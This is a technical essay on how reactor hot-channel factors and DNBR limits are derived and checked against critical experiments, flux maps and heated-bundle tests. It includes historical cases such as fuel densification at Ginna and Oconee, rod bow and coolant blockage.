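HFIR's fuel plates show that plates can share the same errors. Hartanto and colleagues describe an evaluation of all 369 plates in an outer fuel element, which found more uranium than nominal near the centre of the plates and less around the borders. The expected cause was the die used to load the fuel. The *Fuel loading and homogeneity analysis of HFIR design fuel plates* found a similar pattern in X-ray measurements of twelve plates with silicide fuel, with more near the centre and less at the side edges. The deviations in all twelve were within HFIR's specification, so an inspector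 checking one plate at a time would accept them, but an analyst who then treated the deviations as independent would get the wrong number of hot spots.

### A permissible number of hot channels

Requiring every channel to stay within its limit reduces the power a core can produce. Arnsberger and Mazumdar (1972) suggested that it might be better to design a core for a maximum permissible number of hot channels, weighing safety against the plant's efficiency. The statistical methods published at the time covered only the requirement that the most exposed channel stay within its limit, or that every channel do so. Their "Method of Correlated Temperatures" gives the probability of 0, 1, 2 or more hot channels for any chosen hot-channel factor. They compared it with the existing methods on a simplified, hypothetical fast reactor core.

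A calculation with 1,000 independent channels shows what the designer gains. The number of hot channels then closely follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare, independent events. For a 5 percent chance of exceeding the permitted number, the margins are:

| Permitted hot channels | Margin in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.88 |
| 1 | 3.39 |
| 3 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.50 |

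Permitting three hot channels reduces the required margin by almost a full standard deviation. This reduction disappears if the errors are perfectly correlated, because the core then has either no hot channels or 1,000, and the required margin is 1.64 standard deviations whether the designer permits none or ten. A permissible number is therefore useful only if the designer knows how much of the error the channels share. It also assumes that a few failures are tolerable and stay separate, which is an engineering judgement that cannot be derived from the statistics.

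### The limiting rod and the whole core

The 95/95 criterion for DNB applies to the hottest rod, not to the whole core. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* applies a similar criterion to fuel melting in the rods with the highest linear heat rate.

Even if the hottest rod has a 95 percent chance of staying within its limit, the chance that every rod does can be much lower. Suppose a hypothetical core has 1,000 rods, whose errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The hottest rod has exactly a 95 percent chance of staying within its limit. Another 99 rods have one standard deviation more margin than the hottest, and the remaining 900 have two more. The average number of rods over the limit is 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.57, and the chance that at least one exceeds it is about 44 percent. Most of that risk comes from the 99 rods, which far outnumber the hottest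 rod and have less margin than the other 900.

An actual AP1000 at nominal full power is far from its DNBR limits, so the calculation matters mainly for transients that bring the core close to them. A rod that briefly reaches DNB does not necessarily fail.

Westinghouse sets expectations for the whole core in words instead of probabilities. It expects no fuel damage in normal operation or in faults of moderate frequency, though it says it cannot rule out a very small number of rod failures. The plant's cleanup system can handle the radioactive material these would release. For a less frequent class of faults, Westinghouse accepts damage to a small fraction of the rods if operators can bring the reactor to a safe state. In a core with 41,448 rods, for example, 0.1 percent would be 41 rods.

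## How the factors were checked against measurement

Engineers check the factors through several separate comparisons because nobody measures the power of every pellet in a working core. They compare calculated rod powers with measurements in cold mock-ups, calculated power distributions with detector readings from operating reactors, and boiling correlations with tests on electrically heated rods. They can measure the power of individual rods directly only in the mock-ups, which lack the hot, partly used fuel of an operating reactor.

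### Critical experiments

A critical experiment is a mock-up of a core, or part of one, that sustains a chain reaction at almost zero power. The fuel stays cold and barely radioactive, so experimenters can measure how much fission occurred in each rod.

Vilim cites the ZPPR-7 fast-reactor experiments, which gave a power uncertainty of 7 percent at three standard deviations, or 2.3 percent at one. Westinghouse's 5 percent for the AP1000 is a bound at the 95 percent level. For a normal distribution, that implies a standard deviation of about 3 percent, so the AP1000 uncertainty is larger than the ZPPR-7 uncertainty when both are stated at one standard deviation.

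For water-cooled reactors, Holm, Graves and Jaech (1979) checked the calculated power distribution inside an assembly against critical experiments in *Exxon Nuclear Analysis of Power Distribution Measurement Uncertainty for Westinghouse PWR's*. Battelle Pacific Northwest Laboratories had built one simulated 15 × 15 assembly with nine water holes and surrounded it with other fuel. Babcock & Wilcox had built groups of four and nine assemblies, with 17 water-filled or instrument positions in each. Holm and colleagues compared measured and calculated power rod by rod over one-eighth of an assembly.

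These experiments are a good test of how water holes raise the power of nearby rods. However, all the fuel was cold and unused, so none of the experiments tested pin-power reconstruction where it is least accurate, which is when a fresh assembly sits beside a depleted one.

Direct evidence for individual rods at operating temperature is harder to get. In *Nuclear Physics Methodology for Reload Design*, Flores, Jefferies and colleagues (1984) describe how Duke Power checked its rod-power program when it prepared to design its own reloads for two plants. Its engineers compared the program with cold critical experiments, and with a second program for hot, full-power conditions.

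### From a detector reading to a rod's power

Engineers infer the power distribution in an operating core from a flux map, which is a set of neutron measurements taken inside the core. In the Westinghouse plants that Holm and colleagues studied, about 30 percent of the assemblies have a thimble for detectors. A drive mechanism moves a small chamber containing uranium-235 through each thimble at constant speed. Neutrons split the uranium, the fragments ionise a gas, and the resulting current gives the fission rate at each height.

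The reading comes from a tube near the centre of an assembly, not from a fuel rod, and 70 percent of the assemblies give no reading at all. A computer program fills in the rest with calculated ratios. For an assembly at (x, y) and height z, the formula is

P(x, y, z) = L(x, y) × P_c(x, y) × Σ W × A_m(x′, y′, z) ÷ A_c(x′, y′),

divided by a core average so that the result is a relative power.

- A_m is the measured reading in a nearby thimble at (x′, y′), and A_c is the reading the model predicts there.
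- W is the weight given to that thimble. The weights add up to 1.
- P_c is the model's power for the assembly in question.
- L is the model's ratio of rod power to average power within that assembly.

Suppose an assembly has no thimble and the model gives it a power of 1.20. Two equally weighted thimbles nearby read 4 percent and 2 percent above the model's predictions, so the program raises 1.20 by 3 percent to 1.236. If the model's L for the hottest rod is 1.09, the "measured" power of that rod is 1.347.

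The detectors can correct an error that the model makes across the whole neighbourhood, but not an error in L. If the true ratio were 1.13, the hottest rod would be at 1.397, nearly 4 percent above the inferred value, and every detector reading would be the same. The detectors also can't correct an error in P_c that affects only the assembly without a thimble. The vertical profile is more certain because the detector measures it directly in each thimble.

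The "measured" and calculated rod powers both contain the same L, so an error in L cancels when they are compared, and the agreement looks better than it should. Comparing predicted and actual detector readings avoids this problem but does not test the power of individual rods. That evidence has to come from the critical experiments.

### The evidence for 5 percent

Holm and colleagues split the uncertainty of a flux map into three parts and estimated each from separate data. They estimated the first from repeated runs of one detector through the same thimble. The second part was the error in extrapolating from one assembly to another. To estimate it, they took pairs of nearby assemblies that both had thimbles and compared the measured relationship between them with the calculated one. They estimated the third part, the error in L, from the critical experiments. The reactor data covered one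 fuel cycle at each of three plants, Ginna, H. B. Robinson and D. C. Cook.

Combining the components as independent errors gave 95/95 limits that supported the allowances already in use, 5 percent for F_Q and 4 percent for F_ΔH. Exxon Nuclear removed the component values from the public version as proprietary, so outsiders can follow the method but not check the arithmetic.

Holm and colleagues left out the part of the core with control rods because their calculation assumed fully inserted rods, while the real ones were only partly inserted. They expected the calculation to overpredict the peaks there, but the resulting statistics still describe only a core without inserted rods.

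They also found that the average extrapolation error differed between reactors and fuel regions. They pooled the data anyway, reasoning that the differences would show up as extra scatter. That is true for the whole population, but part of the scatter may be a bias in any one reactor. Suppose the pooled standard deviation is 3 percent, of which 2 percent is variation between reactors and 2.2 percent is variation within each. Over all reactors, the error exceeds 5 percent in the harmful direction about 5 percent of the time. In a reactor with a 2 percent bias in that direction, it does so about 9 percent of the time.

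Westinghouse itself cites more evidence for the 1.05 factor in F_Q. According to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, about 1,000 flux maps have confirmed the accuracy of its power distribution calculations. The formal basis for the 5 percent is an older Westinghouse report, WCAP-7308, which used critical experiments and measurements from two plants. It put the uncertainty in the peak linear heat rate below 5 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. A similar analysis gave an uncertainty of 4 percent for the total power of the hottest rod. Westinghouse says hundreds of later measurements worldwide agree with the 5 percent figure.

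The two plants had movable detectors, but the AP1000 has fixed ones. A fixed detector contains material that neutrons gradually use up, so its signal changes over time. This adds a source of error that the older analysis did not include, and Westinghouse relies on separate experiments to quantify it.

Most flux maps also come from steady operation, where the peaks are mild, so they do not test the worst case. Two full-power maps from Ginna gave peak relative powers of 1.48 and 1.49, far below the 2.40 that Westinghouse allows for in the AP1000 before uncertainties. Engineers get some data on less ordinary power shapes from the monthly calibration of the detectors outside the core, when they deliberately shift power up or down the core. Special tests with changing load and xenon have added more.

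### Repeatable readings and an unexplained tilt

Kumar, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Integral Full Core Multi-Physics PWR Benchmark with Measured Data*, estimated the uncertainty of flux maps from an unnamed Westinghouse plant with 193 assemblies. The benchmark, BEAVRS, contains readings at 61 heights in 58 assemblies. They based the estimate on assemblies that the same detector had passed through two or three times under nearly identical conditions.

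A reading at a single height was uncertain by 2 to 12 percent, with the larger errors where the signal was weak. For a whole assembly, the uncertainty averaged about 0.6 percent, and 95 percent of the values were below 1.2 percent. The uncertainty is smaller for an assembly because independent errors partly cancel when readings are added. For example, if 61 equal readings each have an independent error of 5 percent, their sum has an error of 5 ÷ √61, or 0.64 percent. The repeated passes gave a similar result for whole assemblies, with an average of 0.5 percent and 95 percent of the values below 1.5 percent.

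Repeating a measurement reveals random error but not systematic error. A detector with a wrong calibration factor, for example, would have the same error each time. Kumar and colleagues reduced this risk by scaling every detector to its reading in one assembly that all the detectors measured.

The maps also showed that fission rates differed between assemblies in mirror-image positions, which the core models did not predict. The rates should have been nearly equal because the fuel loading was symmetric. The table gives the readings for four such assemblies near the corners of the core, relative to the average of all the instrumented assemblies.

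| Assembly | Start of cycle, almost zero power | Day 66 |
|---|---|---|
| N2 | 0.645 | 0.569 |
| B3 | 0.689 | 0.576 |
| N14 | 0.700 | 0.585 |
| B13 | 0.792 | 0.604 |

A symmetric model has to give all four the same value. Even if that value matched their average exactly, the real rate in B13 would be 12 percent above the model's at the start. That is more than twice the 5 percent allowance, although the core was producing almost no heat at the time. The tilt shrank as the fuel burned, and on day 66 the real rate would be 3.5 percent above the model's.

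Kumar and colleagues removed a linear tilt from the data so that analysts could compare it with symmetric simulations. They acknowledged that this correction hides a real effect that the models leave out. The uncorrected map is more useful to a designer because it shows that a real core can be asymmetric in a way one would not expect from the drawings.

### Heated rod bundles

The DNBR limits depend on tests outside a reactor. Experimenters build a narrow bundle of heated rods with the same diameter, spacing and grids as the fuel, pump water through it, and raise the power until boiling no longer cools the rods effectively. Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues, in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, describe the usual sign as a jump of 20 to 50°F in a rod's temperature in under a second.

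Comparing a test with a correlation requires the local flow and steam content. Instruments typically can't measure these inside the bundle, so a computer program calculates them from the inlet conditions. Kaizer and colleagues give the example of a 5 × 5 bundle, 12 feet tall, with 36 channels, counting those along the walls. Dividing each channel into three-inch lengths gives 1,728 places, and the correlation predicts a different critical heat flux at each one.

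Analysts usually take the prediction at the place with the lowest calculated DNBR rather than where the temperature jumped. The temperature jump doesn't clearly identify one location, because a rod touches four channels, several rods may heat up almost together, and a slightly different temperature criterion could pick a different rod. The place with the lowest calculated DNBR may not be where boiling actually broke down in the test. But analysts will use the same lowest value for a reactor, where they will have no measurement of the true location, so it gives a fairer estimate of the error.

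Each test yields a ratio of measured to predicted critical heat flux. If the ratios have mean m and standard deviation s, the true DNBR is the predicted DNBR multiplied by a ratio drawn from that distribution. For the true value to stay above 1.0 at the 95/95 level, the prediction must be at least

DNBR limit = 1 ÷ (m − k × s),

where k is the 95/95 multiplier for the number of tests, assuming a normal distribution.

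Westinghouse's limit is 1.17 for its WRB-2 correlation and 1.14 for the later WRB-2M. If m is 1 and k is 1.7, a typical value for a few hundred tests, these limits correspond to scatters of about 8.5 and 7 percent, respectively. The lower limit therefore reflects a closer fit to the correlation's own test data and does not show that the fuel cools better.

### Where a correlation applies

The coefficients of a boiling correlation come from test data, so Kaizer and colleagues advise against using the correlation outside the range of the data used to validate it.

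Geometry matters as much as pressure or flow, because a new support grid mixes the water differently and can change the power at which boiling breaks down. The WRB-2M correlation, for example, applies to 17 × 17 fuel with one type of mixing grid. Kaizer and colleagues list more than 20 industry reports on correlations for pressurized water reactors, many written for a specific fuel or grid design.

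The correlation also depends on the program that calculated the local conditions. If another program calculates slightly different flow for the same test, the predicted critical heat flux changes, and so does the scatter. Analysts who move a correlation to a different program, or substantially change the settings of the old one, have to validate it again.

The heated-bundle tests for NuScale's reactor did not include the channel between assemblies, which exchanges water with the outer rows of each assembly. NuScale therefore required at first that the hottest rod never be in an outer row. It later dropped the rule, with the NRC's agreement, on the basis of a physical argument about cooling rather than a test of those rows. The safety analysis always places the hottest rod at an unfavourable position in the interior, and moving it outwards would bring in cooler water from neighbouring assemblies.

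### The regulator's framework

Kaizer and colleagues drew on about 40 years of reviewing boiling correlations to write their framework for the NRC. They define a credible model as one that people can trust for its intended purpose. Credibility in this sense is a yes-or-no decision, but how strong the evidence must be for a yes depends on the use. A reactor safety analysis needs much stronger evidence than a homework problem.

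The framework breaks the decision into three goals:

1. **The experimental data are sound.** The test facility is credible, the measurements are accurate, and the bundle reproduces the conditions around real fuel, including its grids and the distribution of power among the rods.
2. **The model has a sensible basis.** Its form includes the necessary variables, and the analyst can show which data set its coefficients.
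3. **Validation has quantified the error.** The tests cover the region where the reactor will operate, and the final analysis uses the same program and method as the validation.

Each goal divides into smaller ones until a reviewer can judge the evidence for each directly. Under the third goal, reviewers look for sparsely tested regions and for groups of data that should not be pooled. They also look for "non-conservative subregions", where the model tends to predict a critical heat flux higher than the measured value.

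A good overall result can hide such a region. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tests, or 5 percent, fall on the wrong side of a limit. If all 50 come from the 200 tests at low flow, the failure rate there is 25 percent, and a reactor in a low-flow transient has much less protection than the overall 5 percent implies.

The framework can only be used to assess concerns that someone has included in it. Kaizer and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that an explicit list makes omissions easier to find and correct. That is an advantage over unstructured expert judgement, but a reviewer still has to notice what is missing.

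### Startup tests and monitoring

Before a new core reaches full power, engineers test whether its basic physics matches the predictions. They measure the boron concentration in the coolant at which the chain reaction just sustains itself, how reactivity changes with temperature, and how strongly each bank of control rods absorbs neutrons. According to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, the tests cannot create every limiting situation at the start of a core's life, and they mainly check the calculation methods under test conditions. For later reloads, Westinghouse limits the tests to selected safety parameters.

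Kumar and colleagues put the uncertainty of the measured boron concentration at about 22 parts per million (ppm) in the startup tests, compared with a common licensing criterion of 50 ppm for predictions. For the control rod banks, the measurement error was between 2.6 and 7.5 percent. Little information survived about the original instruments, so the researchers based these values mainly on four newer reactors of a different design.

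They also compared measured boron with a core simulator's predictions over the first cycle. The average difference was 25 ppm, which they took as support for their 25 ppm estimate of the measurement uncertainty during operation. However, much of that difference is probably a bias in the model or the meter, because the measured value is above the calculated one at 21 of the 23 points, and random measurement error would fall on both sides about equally.

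Boron concentration is also a property of the whole core. A model could predict it perfectly and still get the hottest rod's location wrong, so plants continue to check the power distribution after startup. Plants with movable detectors typically take a new flux map about once a month. The AP1000's fixed detectors let its monitoring system compare measurement with calculation continuously. Long ion chambers outside the reactor vessel also track the difference in power between the top and bottom halves of the core.

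Operating rules for Westinghouse plants typically require a power cut of at least 1 percent for every 1 percent by which F_Q exceeds its limit. Suppose a map at full power gives an F_Q of 2.73, including allowances, against a limit of 2.60, an excess of 5 percent. A 5 percent power cut lowers the highest linear heat rate to 2.73 × 0.95 = 2.59 times the full-power core average, just inside the limit. The rule works for any excess x because (1 + x)(1 − x) is less than 1. It assumes that the shape of the power distribution stays the same, but inserting control rods to reduce power can change that shape.

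### Calculations checked against other calculations

Where measurements are scarce, analysts often compare one calculation with another. Holm and colleagues ran two flux-map programs on the same Ginna data, and the peak values differed by less than 0.5 percent. Both programs used the same formula and the same calculated ratios, so the agreement shows that the programmers implemented the formula consistently, but it doesn't test whether the ratios were right.

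The NRC review of NuScale's method found that changing the height of the blocks in the flow calculation slightly changed the predicted power at which boiling breaks down, even among block sizes that all seemed small enough. The reviewers judged that this error called for an allowance of 1 percent. NuScale then showed, with samples from across the operating range, that its chosen block size always gave a result about 1 percent on the safe side, and the NRC accepted this instead of a separate allowance.

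The fission matrix method quickly calculates a core's fission distribution from a database of slower simulations. Those simulations randomly sample the paths of individual neutrons, so their results contain statistical noise. In *Uncertainty Quantification for the Fission Matrix Method*, Mascolino (2026) tested formulas for how this noise affects the final answer, using a model of a 250-kilowatt research reactor in Slovenia. The estimated uncertainties agreed with the actual spread among 100 independent simulations to within 5.7 percent for the multiplication factor and 1 percent for the fission distribution.

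Mascolino found that the errors in the database were strongly correlated, but that most of the effect cancelled out in the final result. Because of this, treating the errors as independent worked well here, as earlier users of the method had done in the belief that it was cautious. He still recommends calculating the full set of correlations once for each new system, because the cancellation may not occur everywhere.

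His test covers only statistical noise. All 100 simulations use the same reactor description and nuclear data, so a mistake in either would affect them all equally. The relevant evidence on such mistakes comes from other researchers' comparisons of the method with measurements at the same reactor.

### Clinch River factors in other reactors

Evidence that supports a factor for one reactor may not apply to another. Vilim, who borrowed many of the Clinch River factors himself, warned that they had been used in other designs without justification.

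A factor derived for one reactor may not suit another with different hardware. For example, Vilim's channels were wider than Clinch River's and needed only about half the allowance for errors in flow area. Using Clinch River's larger value for the wider channels would have been wasteful, but using Vilim's smaller value for narrow channels would have covered only about half of the error.

Factors for calculation error are harder to adjust because they describe how well a particular program reproduced particular experiments. The 7 percent from ZPPR-7 is of little use to a designer working with a different type of core or a different program. Later reports that only repeat a published value add no evidence for it.

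## Causes of overheating that the factors did not include

A hot-channel factor can fail in three different ways, and each needs its own remedy.

- **Wrong size.** The factor represents a real cause but allows too little for it, such as 2 percent for fuel density where 4 percent was needed.
- **Missing cause.** Something overheats the fuel that no subfactor on the list represents.
- **Changed population.** The factors were right for the cores they came from, but designers then apply them to cores of another kind.

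More measurements of a known cause of overheating can correct the size of its factor, but they are unlikely to reveal a cause that the factors left out, because nobody has a reason to measure it. The best-documented omission came to light in 1972, when engineers confirmed that fuel pellets were shrinking inside operating reactors.

### Shrinking pellets

Manufacturers press uranium dioxide powder into pellets and heat them until the grains fuse, which leaves small pores. Further heating can close the pores and make the pellets denser, but this takes temperatures of about 2,400 to 2,700°F, according to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Supplement No. 3 to the Safety Evaluation* for Oconee 1, a Duke Power plant. Almost all the fuel in a typical water-cooled reactor is cooler, between 700 and 1,900°F.

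Fission closed the pores in the fuel without the heat otherwise needed. It creates vacant sites in the crystal, which migrate to grain boundaries and surfaces, and the fuel shrinks as the pores disappear. The Commission's staff estimated that uranium atoms in fuel undergoing fission are roughly as mobile as they would be at 2,550°F outside a reactor. Fuel examinations found no such shrinkage in the first 14 hours of operation and suggested that it was complete after about 2,000 hours.

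Densification raises fuel temperatures in three ways. It shortens the column of pellets, which raises the linear heat rate. It also narrows the pellets, which widens the gap to the cladding and makes it harder for heat to leave. Finally, a pellet can jam against the cladding as the column settles and hold up the pellets above it, while the fuel below continues to settle and leaves an empty space in the rod.

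The space left when a column of fuel pellets shortens contains no uranium to absorb neutrons, so more of them reach the neighbouring rods and raise the fission rate there. According to *Plant Materials*, a training text, a 3.66-metre column can shorten by 7.5 cm or more, which is about 2 percent of its length, or the height of six pellets. The pressure of the surrounding water can flatten the unsupported cladding over the space.

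The existing subfactors did not account for power spikes caused by densification. A subfactor for pellet density covers differences between pellets as they leave the factory, but densification changes the pellets afterwards. The rod with the power spike may also match its drawings exactly, because the gap that causes the spike is in the rod beside it.

### The discovery at Ginna

Engineers had observed gaps in the pellet columns of several pressurized water reactors, and densification was confirmed as the cause in early 1972, according to Chubb, Hott and colleagues (1975). That May, the utility that ran the Ginna reactor found damaged fuel during a refuelling outage. An index of the correspondence, released by the NRC (2024), lists collapsed cladding and bowed rods among the problems. The utility did not have enough new assemblies to replace all the defective ones, so it proposed to keep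 operating with some of the defective ones in the core.

Morris Rosen, a technical assistant at the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in the agency's *General Comments on the Ginna Fuel Problem* (1972) that detectors had already shown spikes in neutron flux at many operating reactors, but that people had ignored them until recently. He called the accepted fuel model "significantly different from reality" and in some areas naive.

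His superior, A. Giambusso, replied five days later in a note also titled *General Comments on the Ginna Fuel Problem* (1972). Giambusso thought it premature to judge the fuel model without a detailed re-evaluation. He also disputed that people had ignored the spikes, because he understood that they had considered how significant the spikes were. He conceded that it was reasonable to ask whether they had done so adequately, and whether anyone had known enough to do it.

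On either account, the measurements came before the explanation. A spike on a flux map could have come from a detector fault, a peculiarity of one core or a more general problem, and nothing in the fuel model gave a reason to conclude that the problem was general. A gap far from any detector would probably have gone undetected.

Both men agreed that Ginna could run safely under restrictions. To set them, analysts lowered the permitted cladding temperature in an accident to 1,800°F for the degraded fuel and calculated the highest linear heat rate that would keep the cladding within that limit. Rosen objected that this trades margin in temperature for margin in the peaking factor. The approach works only if degraded fuel behaves acceptably whenever its calculated temperature is low enough, and nobody had shown this for weakened cladding that expands rapidly during an accident.

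Rosen's objection applies to any attempt to use existing margin to cover a newly discovered cause of overheating. Spare margin in linear heat rate can cover a power spike, because a spike is an increase in linear heat rate. It protects a tube flattened by water pressure much less, because the damage is mechanical and a previously acceptable power may now be too high.

The size of the effect was also uncertain. Rosen quoted a witness at the Commission's hearings on emergency cooling who agreed that the combined effects of pellet movement added up to an increase of more than 600 degrees.

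### The spike factor at Oconee

In November 1972 the Commission's staff asked applicants for reactor licences to redo their safety analyses with densification included. The staff prescribed the pessimistic assumptions that the fuel started at a density two standard deviations below average, that its density rose instantly to 96.5 percent of the theoretical maximum, and that the cladding did not creep inwards. In reality the cladding does creep inwards, which narrows the gap between it and the fuel and helps heat escape.

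Analysts represented the gaps by a power spike factor, S(z), which multiplies the local power at height z. Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied Oconee's fuel, calculated it in three steps:

1. Find how much a gap of a given size raises the power of the fuel around it.
2. Combine this with the probability of gaps of each size, to get a distribution of spikes.
3. Combine that distribution with the horizontal power distribution, because a spike matters most where power is already high.

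The result rose almost in proportion to height and reached 1.13 at the top of the core. This is because a gap forms when the fuel below it shrinks and settles, and a pellet near the top has more fuel beneath it.

Because S(z) changes with height, it can move the hottest point as well as raise its power. Suppose a rod's relative power is 1.50 at mid-height, where S(z) is 1.065, and 1.45 near the top, where S(z) is 1.12. The products are 1.60 and 1.62, so the hottest point moves from mid-height to near the top. A single multiplier on the original peak would have left the hottest point at mid-height.

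The Atomic Energy Commission published the effect on several of Oconee's safety figures.

| Quantity | Without densification | With densification |
|---|---|---|
| Average linear heat rate | 5.66 kW/ft | 5.74 kW/ft |
| Lowest DNBR at maximum overpower | 1.55 | About 1.48 |
| Lowest DNBR after loss of power to the pumps | 1.60 | 1.56 |
| Linear heat rate at which fuel melts | 22.2 kW/ft | 20.1 kW/ft |
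| Overpower limit | 114% | 112% |

The existing DNBR margin covered the new cause, since 1.48 was well above the minimum acceptable value of 1.3. The 1.48 was pessimistic because the analysts assumed a power shape that peaked near the top of the core, where the spikes are largest, and the reactor could not reach that shape. Duke Power still proposed the lower overpower limit to restore the original DNBR of 1.55.

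As with the AP1000's smaller spikes, the effect on DNB was less than proportional: a spike of up to 13 percent lowered the DNBR by only 4.5 percent. Against the melting limit, however, the spike would count in full, using up 13 percent of the permitted linear heat rate. A cause that the factors left out could therefore be minor for one limit and serious for another.

The shrinkage accounted for only part of the drop from 22.2 to 20.1 kW/ft. While reviewing the program that calculated fuel temperatures, the staff disagreed with how it treated partial contact between fuel and cladding, and with the credit it took for a central hole that forms in very hot fuel. They required the heat conductance of the gap to be reduced by 25 percent and allowed no credit for the hole. Both effects were already known, but the search for a missing cause revealed that their sizes had been estimated wrongly.

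The loss-of-coolant analysis was more restrictive. With the supplier's fuel model, a peak of 19.8 kW/ft brought the cladding to 2,291°F, just below the 2,300°F limit then in force. The staff's assumptions about the gap reduced the permitted peak to 18.65 kW/ft, and an allowance for a possible tilt in power across the core reduced it to 16.80 kW/ft. To stay below this value, operators had to keep the control rods within a narrower band than Duke Power had proposed.

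The hot-channel factor in that analysis was 1.014, and this 1.4 percent allowance was too small to cover a 13 percent spike. Any protection Oconee had against densification therefore came from margin elsewhere in the design.

### Why S(z) returned to 1.0

The lasting remedy was to make denser pellets, which have fewer pores to lose and so shrink less. *A review of irradiation-induced densification in uranium dioxide fuel* concluded that manufacturers could routinely make stable pellets and that densification would no longer be a problem in water-cooled reactors. According to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, modern manufacturing has essentially eliminated the significant effects of densification, and the accepted S(z) for Westinghouse fuel is now 1.0.

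A factor of 1.0 adds no margin, but this one is based on evidence about how the fuel is made. That is a better reason than HFIR has for its plate-swelling factor, which is 1.0 because data are lacking. The evidence applies only to pellets made in much the same way, so a factory that changed its powder or heating process would have to show again that its pellets were stable.

Designers have also kept the less dramatic effects of densification in their calculations. The shorter pellet column raises the AP1000's average linear heat rate by about 0.2 percent, compared with 1.4 percent under the pessimistic assumptions for Oconee. The factors did not include densification in 1971, but according to Global Nuclear Fuel's *Densification Testing*, designers have routinely considered it since 1972, including its effects on stored heat and the possibility of collapsed cladding.

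Cladding collapse needed a separate remedy. Duke Power first planned to fill only some of Oconee's fuel rods with pressurized helium, which pushes back against the water outside and makes the cladding less likely to flatten. Eventually all of the rods received it. Rosen had warned in 1972 that only adequate experience in reactors could show whether pressurized rods would also degrade. Similar rods at two other plants had begun to provide that experience, running for about 13,000 hours without collapsing.

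### Rod bow and reserved margin

Where bowed rods come closer together, the channel between them narrows and the water cools them less well. Bowing was already a concern at Ginna. The summary of a July 1972 meeting, listed in the NRC index, contains a request for inspectors to review how plants monitored flux peaks, because the hot-channel factor might have increased.

Westinghouse covers the AP1000's rod bow penalty, at most about 2 percent, with the margin between its design limits and its safety analysis limits on DNBR. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* also assigns part of this margin to "unanticipated DNBR penalties", an explicit allowance for causes not yet identified.

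The usefulness of such a reserve depends on its size and on whether the next problem affects the DNBR. With a safety analysis limit of 1.40 and a design limit of 1.22, for example, the reserve would be 13 percent of the DNBR, or 11 percent after the deduction for rod bow. That would easily cover an effect the size of Oconee's densification penalty, but it would not protect against fuel melting or collapsed cladding. Each newly discovered penalty that a designer subtracts from the reserve also leaves less for later ones, and the safety case looks the same until the reserve is gone.

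If a plant's measured F_ΔH is lower than its safety analysis assumes, designers can use the difference to offset the rod bow penalty instead of drawing on the reserve. This is reasonable as long as the plant keeps measuring F_ΔH and nobody counts the same difference twice.

Westinghouse calculates the maximum penalty at an average assembly burnup of 24,000 megawatt-days per tonne. It does not increase the penalty at higher burnups because older assemblies run at lower power. That reasoning would need to be reassessed if a loading pattern kept high-burnup assemblies at high power.

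### Blocked coolant

Subfactors for coolant flow cover small deviations, such as a channel that is slightly too narrow or an orifice that is slightly too small. They leave out blockage by an object lodged in the coolant path, and no tolerance limits its effect. In 1966 a flow blockage melted fuel at Enrico Fermi 1, the reactor for which engineers first adopted the statistical rule.

A more cautious rule for combining subfactors would help little against a blockage. In Vilim's small fast reactor, halving the flow at the same power would raise the temperature at the cladding hot spot by roughly 309°F. His factors allow for a rise of 91°F, and adding the random errors directly, which is more cautious, increases that allowance only to 136°F.

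The NRC's *Reactor Operating Experiences 1972-1974* (1975) describes a less serious case at a water-cooled test reactor. Workers shut the reactor down to repair a leaking vent line. When they removed a cover plate, they found that the strainer in the inlet pipe had broken up. The coolant had carried wire mesh, two retaining bars and pieces of the bottom plate downstream. Nobody had inspected the strainer since it was installed about four years earlier.

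The workers removed the fuel, drained the system and searched the pipes. They recovered everything except a triangular piece of plate about two inches on each side, which the investigators concluded was not between the strainer and the core. The fuel was undamaged, but a fragment could have lodged against a fuel element and greatly reduced its coolant flow. The strainer was too flimsy, and it covered almost the whole circumference of its housing, although the design showed it set further back. The replacement had plate three times as thick and about two and a half times the flow area.

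The engineers fixed the blockage problem by changing the hardware rather than the hot-channel factors. A subfactor large enough to cover a blocked element would have drastically cut the reactor's permitted power at all times, to guard against a blockage that a stronger strainer makes unlikely.

Deposits build up slowly on fuel and can shift power from one part of a core to another. The factors covered tolerances on pellets, rods and flow, but not this effect.

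### When the cores change

In 1996 engineers found that some safety limits for boiling water reactors were not conservative for the cores that plants were using. A statistical limit depends on how many rods are close to it, so it can become unsafe even when its subfactors contain no errors.

In the earlier example of 1,000 rods, 99 had one standard deviation more margin than the hottest rod and 900 had two standard deviations more, which gave a 44 percent chance that at least one rod exceeded its limit. If a new loading pattern flattened the power distribution so that 399 rods had one standard deviation more margin than the hottest and 600 had two, that chance would rise to 83 percent, even though the hottest rod would be no hotter and every uncertainty would be the same.

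Flatter power distributions let a core produce more power within the same peak limit, so designers have a commercial reason to move towards the cores for which an old statistical limit is weakest. The obvious remedy is to recalculate the limit for each new core design instead of relying on a generic one.

In 1972, Rosen worried about a similar drift. Each new generation of plants had a higher power rating than the last, while experience with fuel at high burnup was still limited. He pointed out that Indian Point 2 was about to start with a full core of unpressurized rods, the kind most prone to collapse.

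### Other layers of protection

Reactors have other protections against overheating besides hot-channel factors. The AP1000 has two automatic trips that shut the reactor down if the combination of temperature, pressure and vertical power balance approaches the limits for boiling or overpower. Its monitoring system also uses thermocouples and coolant loop temperatures, and raises an alarm if the power distribution looks abnormal. The plant can also clean the coolant if some fuel rods fail.

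The reply is strongest on consequences, since a reactor can tolerate some failed fuel, and the Commission's staff agreed unanimously that restricted operation was justifiable at Ginna. It is weaker on detection, because flux readings and a refuelling inspection revealed the densification, and a repair to a leaking vent revealed the broken strainer. A trip based on loop temperatures could not have found either problem in time, because a spike in a few rods barely changes the coolant's average temperature.

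The trips also depend partly on the factors, because engineers choose the power at which a trip operates by calculating how close the hottest rod would then be to its limits. If the calculation leaves out a cause of overheating, the trip setting does not account for it either. This happened at Oconee, where the 114 percent overpower limit came from an analysis that did not include gaps in the fuel. A single cause can also disable several instruments at once, and one report in the NRC collection concerns such a common-mode failure of detectors inside a core.

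Inspection and flux mapping found most of these causes because they can reveal anomalies that nobody has predicted. Someone must then ask what an anomaly implies about the fuel model. Giambusso noted that the Commission had recently created an Office of Operations Evaluation to study operating experience, which suggests that its managers had recognised that this follow-up was weak.

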